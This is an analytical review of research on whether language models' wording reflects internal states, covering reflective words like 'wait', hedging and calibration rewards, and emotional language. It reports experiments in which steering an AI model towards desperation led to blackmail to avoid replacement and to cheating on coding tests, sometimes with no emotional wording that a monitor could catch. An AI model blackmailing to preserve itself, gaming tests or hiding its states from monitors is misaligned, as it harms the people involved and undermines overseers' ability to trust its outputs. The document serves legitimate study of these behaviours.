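Reasoning effort gives a more direct comparison, because the user sets it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote "wait" 0.4 times per 1,000 tokens at low effort and 0.8 times at both medium and high effort, so the rate didn't distinguish medium from high. A model that writes more at high effort may still produce more "wait"s in total, but the length of its chain of thought would then be a simpler measure.

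### Banning the words

Wang and colleagues tested whether models need reflective words. Their method, NoWait, lowers the scores of these words so much that the model almost never picks them. They built a list of these words by running QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collecting frequent words from its chains of thought. NoWait suppresses every token that contains a listed word, except for matches they excluded by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

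The table gives the change in the length of the output and, after the comma, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | −30%, +4.3 | −16%, −2.0 | −31%, +1.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −28%, +6.0 | −26%, −0.7 | −23%, +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −13%, −0.8 | −16%, +2.0 | −14%, −2.2 |

The output became considerably shorter, with no consistent loss of accuracy. The small changes in accuracy mean little because AIME has only 30 problems a year, so with five runs per problem, two points is three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the scoring, which counted any solution that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong. A model that writes less reaches that limit less often, even if its reasoning is no better.

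Other models did worse. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the models learned, though their smaller size may also contribute. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL wrote 60% less, but its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5%, a loss of about a fifth of its correct answers. The abstract's claim that the method works "without compromising model utility" is therefore too strong.

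The models that kept their accuracy under the ban continued to check their work using other words, so their results don't show that reflection is useless. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution and tested its result in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. A count of "wait" would be zero for the shorter response, even though it contains the necessary checks.

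The result also doesn't show that the words were uninformative when the model was free to use them. A word can be a good sign of deliberation even if banning it doesn't affect the deliberation. And because the method bans "but", "now" and "any" along with "wait", we can't tell how much of the saving is due to "wait" itself.

### Adding the word

Budget forcing, a method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. When a model is about to end its chain of thought, the software appends "Wait" to make it continue. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model to wait or reflect can improve its performance.

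In budget forcing, software adds the word "wait", so the word can't be a sign of the model's state. But it still affects everything the model computes afterwards. A "wait" that the model produces itself may therefore both result from the model having detected a problem and cause it to check for one. Budget forcing is evidence only of the second effect. Part of any gain may also come from having more text in which to work, so a fair test needs a comparison with a neutral word.

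Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step in OLMo-3's solutions. According to a language model that judged the continuations, "Wait," made the final zero-RL model revise the correct step 15.3 percentage points more often than "Next," did. In the base model, the difference was 6.7 points.

These figures are unreliable, however, so the experiment is inconclusive. On 40 continuations that human experts also labelled, the judge detected only 27% of the revisions. An automatic check for changed numbers found no difference between the two words, but another model confirmed only five of the 50 flagged changes it reviewed.

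The same judge also got a trend wrong. On a sample of 60 sentences, it found that the share of revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during OLMo-3's zero-RL training, but the experts' labels show a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second judge came close to the experts.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identify reflection without using keywords in *First Try Matters*. A model often reaches an answer partway through its chain of thought and then continues for a long time. They had a language model mark every line that contains a possible answer, and they treated everything after the first such line as reflection. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the 426 answers they checked.

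The study covers eight reasoning models and 3,427 solutions from each. Over 90% of the reflections either kept the previous answer or replaced a correct answer with another correct one. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

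A check can be real even if it confirms the answer, though, and most checks will do so if most first answers are right. The share of wrong answers that the later text repairs is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19 in 100 first answers were therefore wrong, and further thinking would have repaired, on balance, almost four of those 19, or about one in five. This is a rough estimate, because the program that detected the first answer makes mistakes. But a one-in-five chance of repairing a wrong answer is useful, even if it takes many tokens.

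The study also gives no way to assess any "wait" that comes before the first answer. If a model corrects a wrong sign halfway through a derivation, the correction counts as part of the first attempt.

To test how reflective training data affect a model, they cut solutions off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two models on each version. All versions had the same number of tokens. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the most reflective data than with the least. Better first answers account for 3.75 of those points. The text after the first answer accounts for only 0.3, although it grew by an average of 5,636 tokens per solution.

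So the examples determined how much the models appeared to reflect but hardly changed their ability to correct a wrong answer. Even examples made up entirely of successful corrections didn't help the models correct themselves more often. A count of reflective words would probably have risen along with the length of the text and the accuracy. Anyone who saw only the count and the accuracy could easily conclude that the models had become more accurate by catching their mistakes.

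The finding also suggests another explanation for the physics model. If most reflection only confirms an answer, fine-tuning can remove nearly all of it with little loss of accuracy, even if the model has not become better at setting up problems. Comparing the accuracy of first answers before and after fine-tuning would help decide between the two explanations.

### Comparing the text with the activations

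In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at different points in the chain of thought. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes can predict the answer long before the text states it. They can do so only later in the chain on hard questions that require several steps. Much of the text on easy questions therefore comes after the answer is largely settled, which fits the finding that most reflection confirms the existing answer.

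However, places where the text backtracks or announces a new insight tend to occur where the probe registers a change in the answer the model favours. If a model wrote such passages purely out of habit, they should be just as common where the probed answer stays the same. Together with the results on planted errors, this is good evidence that a real change of direction in the text often accompanies a change inside the model.

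This only partly applies to a count of "wait". In their version of this method, Kou and colleagues have a language model find the turning points in the text instead of searching for a word. "Wait, 2 is 2/1" would add to a word count, but a careful reader wouldn't see it as a turning point. Also, if the probed answer changes only after the model has written "wait", the word may have helped cause the change instead of reflecting it.

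Zhu and colleagues compared the activations at tokens directly before "wait" with those at identical tokens elsewhere, such as full stops not followed by reflection. The two groups are clearly separate in both a reasoning model and its base model. Some difference is inevitable, because a network that is about to write "wait" has to compute a high score for that word, which requires different activations.

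Their steering experiment used the average difference between the two groups as its direction. Strengthening the direction improved performance by up to 12% on reasoning benchmarks, and suppressing it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss in performance. The direction clearly affects more than a single word, but steering towards "wait" also adds more "wait"s to the text, which is how budget forcing works. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could strengthen the direction while banning the reflective words. If accuracy still improved, at least part of the effect would not depend on those words.

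## Hedging words as a measure of uncertainty

Uncertainty is easier to check than deliberation. If a model answers "probably 1961", a researcher can ask the same question 20 more times and count how many answers agree. The researcher can also collect all the answers that contain "probably" and see how many are right.

A model's wording is faithful if it matches how settled the model is on an answer, which researchers call its intrinsic confidence, and calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Intrinsic confidence is measured by how often the model's repeated answers agree. A model that has learned a false date may give it 20 times out of 20, so "I'm certain" would describe the model's state accurately and still mislead the reader about the date. Agreement is an imperfect measure of intrinsic confidence, since a lower temperature makes the answers more alike without changing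 what the model has learned.

### Calibration and a change of meaning

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual score for the mismatch is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

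Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m is the share that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the result depends on the number of bins and where they begin. When confidence is expressed in words, each phrase can serve as a bin, but someone has to decide what number it stands for.

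In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a new model to sound more confident than its old one. The new model makes just as many mistakes but uses "probably" only for its weakest answers.

| Per 1,000 answers | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with "probably" | 300 | 100 |
| Share of these that are right | 70% | 45% |
| Plain answers | 700 | 900 |
| Share of these that are right | 90% | 88.3% |
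| Wrong answers in total | 160 | 160 |

The new model uses "probably" two thirds less often, so someone who counts the word may conclude that the model has less to be unsure about. A user who learned to read "probably" as 70% will now overestimate the accuracy of those answers by 25 percentage points. But the ECE, using the old meanings of 70% for "probably" and 90% for answers without it, is only about 4 points (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.017), because the word has become rare. An analyst should therefore report the accuracy of each phrase as well as the average.

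"Probably" is in one respect a better warning of error in the successor model. Answers containing the word are 43 percentage points less accurate than answers without it, compared with 20 points for the earlier model. But the word appears in only 55 of the successor's 160 wrong answers, down from 90. Checking 100 new answers that contain "probably" would be enough to re-estimate their accuracy to within about 10 points.

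### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, scored the fit between wording and intrinsic confidence. For a response with n assertions A,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

The confidence conf(A) is 1 minus the share of 20 new answers that contradict A. A second language model estimates the decisiveness dec(A), which is the probability a reader would assign to A based only on the wording. If "I think he was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 0.6 and 5 of the 20 new answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.75 and the score is 0.85.

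In one study, five GPT and Gemini models answered two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, none of them hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed, so a count of hedges would have been zero whether a model was certain or not. When told to hedge if they were uncertain, the models hedged more often, but they hedged some answers they were confident in and stated some uncertain ones plainly.

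The cMFG score compares models by averaging their faithfulness over ten equal ranges of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57, and the best result with any prompt was 0.70.

Those scores are even weaker than they look. If a model words every answer with the same decisiveness d, and every range of confidence contains answers, its cMFG is

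1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

This is 0.5 for d = 1 but 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model that attached the same "possibly" to everything would score higher than every model in the experiment, even though its wording would carry no information about its confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. The score detects overconfident wording well, but a higher score may only mean that the model hedges more, so it needs to be read alongside the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

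### How preference training discourages hedges

The models' reluctance to hedge probably comes in part from training on human preferences. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts, most of which asked for some expression of confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed uncertainty 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The models' wording therefore carried some information about accuracy, but an expression of certainty didn't reliably mean that the answer was right.

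To find out where this overconfidence came from, they compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The base and fine-tuned versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. They also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. This reward model may differ from those used to train the commercial models.

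The preference data behind it show a smaller effect. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. But expressions of certainty were also more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so these figures suggest a dislike of any phrase that states a level of confidence almost as much as a dislike of doubt. In direct comparisons, which are better evidence of a dislike of doubt, people preferred hedged texts 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

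Readers also treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on "I'm certain". Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback, and five of the first 20 rounds had answers with misleading wording. In the later, well-calibrated rounds, participants averaged 86% if those five answers had been confident and wrong, and 98% if they had been hesitant and right. The figures are rough, with only 25 people per group, but they suggest that users of an overconfident model will be slow to relearn what its words mean.

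### The same phrase on different questions

An analyst could still use a phrase that doesn't carry its everyday meaning, as long as the model applied it consistently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They told each model to add one expression of confidence to every answer. For each phrase, they measured the accuracy of the answers containing it on one part of a dataset and used that to predict accuracy elsewhere.

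| Source of the confidence estimate | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Phrases, calibrated on the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| Phrases, calibrated on a different dataset | 17.7 points |
| Percentages stated by the model | 16.6 points |

The low error within a dataset is weak evidence that the phrases are informative. If a phrase is unrelated to whether an answer is right, the answers that contain it are right as often as the others, so the dataset's overall accuracy perfectly predicts their accuracy. The percentages were also at a disadvantage because nobody recalibrated them on sample answers.

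Answers containing a given phrase tended to be more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall (the average correlation was 0.76), so "fairly certain" can indicate a higher chance of being correct in an easy subject than in a hard one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets. The average rank correlation was only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's best answers in one subject often didn't in another. Small samples probably don't explain this, because the correlation stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases that occurred at least 100 times.

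They also count it as a failure that few phrases had an accuracy below 10%. But three of the datasets have yes-or-no questions, which a model would get right half the time by guessing at random.

Error rose less across datasets for the best models, such as GPT-4o, where it went from 8.6 to 11.8 points. An analyst who knows each question's subject can also calibrate separately for each subject, but this requires labelled answers in every one.

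*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when users wrote anxiously or the scenario was severe. A fall in probability language could therefore come from a change in users' tone or scenarios rather than in the model's uncertainty.

### Counting hedges and checks in the chain of thought

Reasoning models also hedge while they work, and *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) uses those hedges to predict whether the final answer is right. It counts both hedging phrases and phrases in which the model says it is checking something, on the theory that a doubt matters less if the model then tests it.

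Because models differ in vocabulary, each one gets its own dictionaries:

1. Four language models list words that people use when they are unsure, and words for testing an answer. The words that most of them agree on become seeds, such as "maybe" and "possibly" for hedging and "recheck" and "prove" for verifying.
2. The software takes 90 chains of thought from the model it will monitor and keeps every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of them.
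3. It converts the phrases and seeds into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Phrases clearly closer to one group of seeds go into that dictionary, and it discards the rest.

With h hedges and v verifying phrases in a chain of thought, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h/(v + 1)

Six hedges with two checks give a ratio of 2, and six hedges with five checks give a ratio of 1. The full SELFDOUBT score puts the ratio and the percentage confidence that the model states after its answer on a common scale, then combines them so that a lower ratio or a higher stated confidence raises the score.

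The tests cover seven models and 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions from three datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.790 |
| Length of the chain of thought and stated confidence | 0.775 |
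| Ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.741 |
| Length alone | 0.696 |

The ratio is informative and needs only one answer, while the agreement measure needs ten. But SELFDOUBT beat length combined with stated confidence in only 12 of 21 comparisons, which could be chance. Counting words and asking the model how confident it is could therefore provide most of SELFDOUBT's practical value.

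A quarter of the chains of thought contained no hedges, and 96.1% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. One reviewer re-examined the 54 wrong answers and attributed all but eight to faulty answer keys or ambiguous questions, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. But the reviewer didn't re-examine the answers marked right, some of which may also have been marked incorrectly, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

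Models differ widely in how often they avoid hedging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53% of cases, and 98% of those answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in 7 of 775 cases, and 4 of those 7 answers were right. For these two models and Grok, the researchers could see only the provider's summary of the chain of thought. The hedge counts therefore depend partly on how the provider writes the summary, which it could change without changing the model's reasoning.

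The dictionaries transfer well to new subjects. When the researchers built them from a different dataset, the average AUROC of the full score fell by only 0.3 points, excluding Gemini, for which it fell by 4. The cutoffs for admitting a phrase matter more. Scaling them up or down by as much as half changed the full score's AUROC by at most 2.5 points, but the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 12.6. Pandey and colleagues also standardised the scores within each dataset for the main comparison, so the AUROC figures don't show whether a ratio of 2 means the same accuracy in law as in physics; Liu and colleagues' phrases did not indicate the same accuracy across subjects.

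Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when a model's style changes. Training can change it, as Kou and colleagues found with "wait". A simple test would be to repeat the experiment while instructing the model to avoid hedging words. If the model followed the instruction and its accuracy stayed the same, every chain of thought would count as hedge-free, and the share of hedge-free chains with right answers would drop from 96% to about 80%.

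### Prompts that ask for honest wording

Since models seldom hedge by default, several teams have tried to make the models' wording more faithful. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

They then had a language model write longer system prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful type described the model as highly sensitive to its own certainty and gave it examples of hedges. To see which part helped, they also tested prompts without the description. These are the average scores on one set of factual questions.

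| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

In most rows, the prompts that only encourage hedging account for more than half of the gain. No score exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by hedging everything equally. These averages can't show whether the models learned to hedge in the right places, though they may well have. Human reviewers preferred the new responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the new responses were more useful to read, but not that the hedging matched the models' intrinsic confidence, which reviewers can't see.

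Yona and colleagues' method for scoring decisiveness correlated only 0.21 with human ratings of hedged answers, while the later study's revised method reached 0.67. Small differences in cMFG between the two studies therefore mean little. The problem doesn't affect the earlier finding that models didn't hedge by default, because that finding doesn't depend on fine gradations of decisiveness.

The other option is to fine-tune the model to hedge more accurately. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, by Eikema and colleagues.

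### Can a reward for calibration escape Goodhart's law?

Instead of rewarding a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a developer can reward confidence that turns out to be justified, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

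p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right, and by finding answers with a higher p. To train words instead of numbers, a developer could fix "probably" at 0.7. A later model that used the word for answers that are right 45% of the time would then lose an average of (0.7 − 0.45)², or about 0.06, per answer compared with stating 45%. Rewording alone is the easiest way to game a count of hedging words, but it can't earn a calibrated model more here because the reward depends on how well its words match whether its answers are right.

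A small change to the formula can bring the problem back, such as replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, which has no upper limit. An answer with an even chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model states its confidence accurately. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is a better score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason to use a bounded penalty.

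The bonus for a right answer also must not depend on the stated confidence, q. If a developer raised the bonus from 1 to 1 + q to encourage confident correct answers, a model with probability p of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 1.5p, for example 90% when its chance of being right is 60%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards whose bonus varies with confidence and reports that models exploit them on practical datasets.

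Even the sound version guarantees honest confidence only on the kinds of question in the training data. If the history questions in that data are easy, a model might learn to sound certain about all history questions, and it would then sound too certain about harder ones. The test that Liu, Zong and colleagues ran on phrases would detect this by training on some datasets and measuring how accurate the answers with each phrase are on others, without recalibrating.

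*RL-ARC* (2026) trains a model using the confidence it expresses during its reasoning as well as in its answer. This may change how the model hedges in its chain of thought. If it does, SELFDOUBT's dictionaries of the words to count will need rebuilding.

A reward tied to correctness also pushes a model's hedging to match how likely its answer is to be right, which doesn't always reflect its internal state. For example, training would reward the model that gives the same false date 20 times out of 20 for adding "I'm not sure". If the date didn't change, the wording would become better calibrated but less faithful to the model's internal state. That would help a reader who wants the right date, but an analyst who wants to know how settled the model's answer is would have to go back to asking the question 20 times.

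## Emotional language as a measure of emotional states

After a user twice rejected its answers to a number puzzle, Google's open model Gemma wrote, "I am deeply frustrated with my repeated failures." A researcher can find out how settled a model is on an answer by asking the same question 20 times, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a statement like Gemma's describes the model's internal state.

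When Gemma writes a sentence expressing frustration, we can't take it as a direct report, as we might if a colleague had said it. Gemma learned from text by countless frustrated people, and it could write much the same line for a character in a story. But it also learned to write working code from text, so the origin of the words can't show that nothing behind them affects what the model does.

Both readers tend to confuse a question about function with a question about experience. The question about function is whether something in the computation that accompanies frustrated wording also changes the model's behavior, and experiments can answer it. The question about experience is whether the model feels anything, which measuring its behavior doesn't settle. An internal state, in the sense used so far, requires only that something in the computation has this effect on behavior, whether or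 not the model feels anything.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a function in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left one direction per emotion. They then removed from each direction the main ways activations vary across neutral text.

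The instructions for the stories banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the "desperate" direction is unlikely to merely detect the word "desperate", a common weakness of probes. In one check, a user cheerfully writes that a dose of Tylenol has taken away all their pain. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" direction became more active.

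The directions also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

These directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point rather than a lasting mood, and they respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters as well as the assistant's. High activity in the "desperate" direction therefore means that the concept of desperation is active in the model at that moment, and the desperation may be the user's or a character's. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion when the text doesn't express it. The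 probe worked on held-out dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content.

### Steering towards desperation and calm

To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers steered the model in two situations. In one, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test. In the other, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The test lists contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model can cheat with a formula that gives wrong totals for other lists.

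| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% when the strength on the "desperate" direction was raised from −0.1 to +0.1. The strength is a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations.

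Pushing the model opposite ways along these directions had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the directions influence conduct. If steering had simply disrupted the model, both pushes would probably have had similar effects. The directions may make the situation look more urgent, or make the model play a more desperate character. Either would count as a function without showing that the model feels desperate. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so the effects can't be explained simply by negative emotions making the model behave worse.

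### Cheating without emotional wording

In the blackmail scenario, steering the model towards "desperate" changed both its behaviour and its words. It wrote frantic reasoning such as "It's my only chance to survive."

In the coding task, the model's emotional language could fail to match its emotional state. In a run steered towards "desperate", the model noted that the last test was too slow, looked for a formula and used it to cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues found "no clearly visible signs of desperation or emotion in the transcript". Steering away from "calm" also led to cheating in every run, but there the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Searching these transcripts for signs of agitation would have caught only the second cheat.

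Emotional wording can change in the opposite direction from what someone monitoring a model would expect. When the researchers steered the model away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often and wrote with more confidence and fewer moral doubts, so a count of anxious words would probably have fallen as its behavior got worse.

The finding about the coding task comes from reading transcripts. Sofroniew and colleagues don't report how many emotional words the model used with and without steering. They say that visible signs of emotion generally increased with steering strength, so a careful count might have found a difference. Steering is also artificial, and the model's wording and conduct may be mismatched less often when a situation itself activates the direction. But they found a similar mismatch in an unsteered run, in which the "desperate" direction was highly active while the model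 decided on blackmail, and the email it then wrote was polite and businesslike.

A lack of emotional wording is strong evidence against an emotional state only if that state usually produces such wording. Suppose desperation is active in 20% of transcripts, and emotional wording appears in 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Finding such wording raises the probability of desperation from 20% to 60%, while finding none lowers it only to about 16%.

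### Distressed wording in Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) began with the models' words instead of their activations. The researchers gave models from seven families a task and then repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without getting 150 as an intermediate result.

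Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the most negative quotation in each response and rated it from 0 to 10. On this scale, "i am confused" gets 1 or 2, and "i am going insane" gets 5 or 6. The instructions rule out counting repeated attempts or long effort as distress, so the score measures only wording. A second judge's ratings of 260 responses had a correlation of 0.79 with Claude Sonnet 4's. The two judges mostly agree about wording, but their agreement doesn't show that the wording reflects an internal state.

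Some high scores also look like mistakes. The open model OLMo's highest score on ordinary user requests was a 5, for a passage about font settings that contains the phrase "unbearable text mode".

These errors are small compared with the difference between model families. In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's results scored 5 or higher, versus less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini, Google's commercial model, was very self-critical but stayed coherent, while Gemma sometimes broke down into capital letters and crying emojis. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah extended the conversations to 20 turns of neutral rejection and found that the average kept climbing and then stayed high.

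Being stuck wasn't enough to cause the escalation. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, the average score for puzzle responses stayed at about 1.7. The model's own earlier replies also contributed. When Soligo and colleagues hid them, about 14% of puzzle responses scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the model could see them. Some of the escalation may be the model repeating its own words. But the hidden replies also contained the failed attempts, so the test can't separate the effect of the emotional words from that of seeing the failures.

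The later stages of training account for much of the difference between model families. Soligo and colleagues had the base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The base models expressed similar amounts of distress, but further training raised the amount in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. Qwen's calm wording could therefore mean that training reduced a distress-like state, or only that it made distressed language rarer.

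### Training on the expression itself

Soligo and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Gemma to respond more calmly. This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They used 280 pairs, all from number puzzles. In each pair, the preferred answer had a distress score of 0 or 1 and the other scored at least 3.

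The share of responses that scored 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions and ordinary requests, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

Fine-tuning on calm answers alone failed. Gemma's replies became longer, more than doubling on some questions. The extra length may partly explain the failure, because the judge rates the worst quotation in a response, and a longer response gives it more quotations to choose from.

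The DPO pairs rank answers directly by the emotion they express, sometimes based on a small difference in wording. In one published pair, the rejected answer contains "I am deeply frustrated with my repeated failures" and scores 3. The preferred answer scores 0, although it contains "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". From that pair, a model could learn to avoid the word "frustrated" while still writing that it feels terrible.

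In one of two tests of whether the training had changed more than Gemma's wording, Soligo and colleagues repeated it but altered only some of the network's layers. Altering layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as altering all of them, while altering only layers from 40 onwards did little. If Gemma had only learned to swap words just before output, altering the late layers should have been enough. However, a network may also determine the tone of a reply in its middle layers, so this result rules out only the shallowest kind of suppression.

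In the other test, they scored how strongly the middle-layer activations already favoured each word, a simple version of the methods that turn activations into words. They averaged the scores for about 1,200 emotion words and compared them with the normal level for ordinary conversations. Around the points where distress appeared in 12 conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one. They also ran both versions on the same text, from one long, frustrated conversation, so the trained version's calmer replies couldn't affect the result. Its scores for negative emotions were still much lower.

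This is the better of the two tests, but it still depends on the wording. It measures how strongly the middle layers favour words for anger or sadness, so training that makes a model less likely to write such words could lower the scores without changing anything else. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because the sentiment of the text is almost the only thing to check a detector against.

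### Telling success from suppression

If the distress affected only the original model's wording, the training succeeded if the wording became calmer. If the distress also made the model give up or invent solutions, the training must make these rarer too. Invented solutions are easy to count because the puzzles have no solution, so any solution the model offers is false.

| Test after training | The state has changed | Only the wording has changed |
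|---|---|---|
| Giving up or inventing solutions after rejection | Rarer, if distress had contributed to it | As common as before, in calmer words |
| Emotion directions found from stories that don't name the emotion | Less active after rejection | About as active as before |
| Phrases the judge overlooked, such as "I feel terrible" | Also rarer | As common as before, or more so |

Soligo and colleagues don't report how often Gemma gave up or invented solutions before and after training. They say their tests mostly produced self-criticism, with little change in behaviour, though they saw some refusals from Gemini, which once wrote that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

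The trained model could still produce distressed text. They took extremely distressed responses, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, reworded them, and had the trained model continue. Its continuations scored 5 or higher 38% of the time, about as often as the base model's and less often than those of Gemma before the training. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to conversations that start calmly. The result is not clear evidence of suppression, since any model that can continue a text in its existing style will write some distress here.

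Overall, the evidence favours some internal change, but it doesn't show that a state that had influenced behaviour became weaker. Soligo and colleagues add that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it couldn't strategically hide strong internal states. They are more worried about capable models, which might learn to act on a state such as anger towards a user without expressing it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising emotional expression may teach a model to hide such states, and that this could spread to other kinds of dishonesty.

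After such training, the distress score can no longer serve as an independent check.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

Another approach is to change a model's internal state in a known way, ask the model about that state, and check its answer against the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with concepts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. He told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, added a concept's direction to them in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

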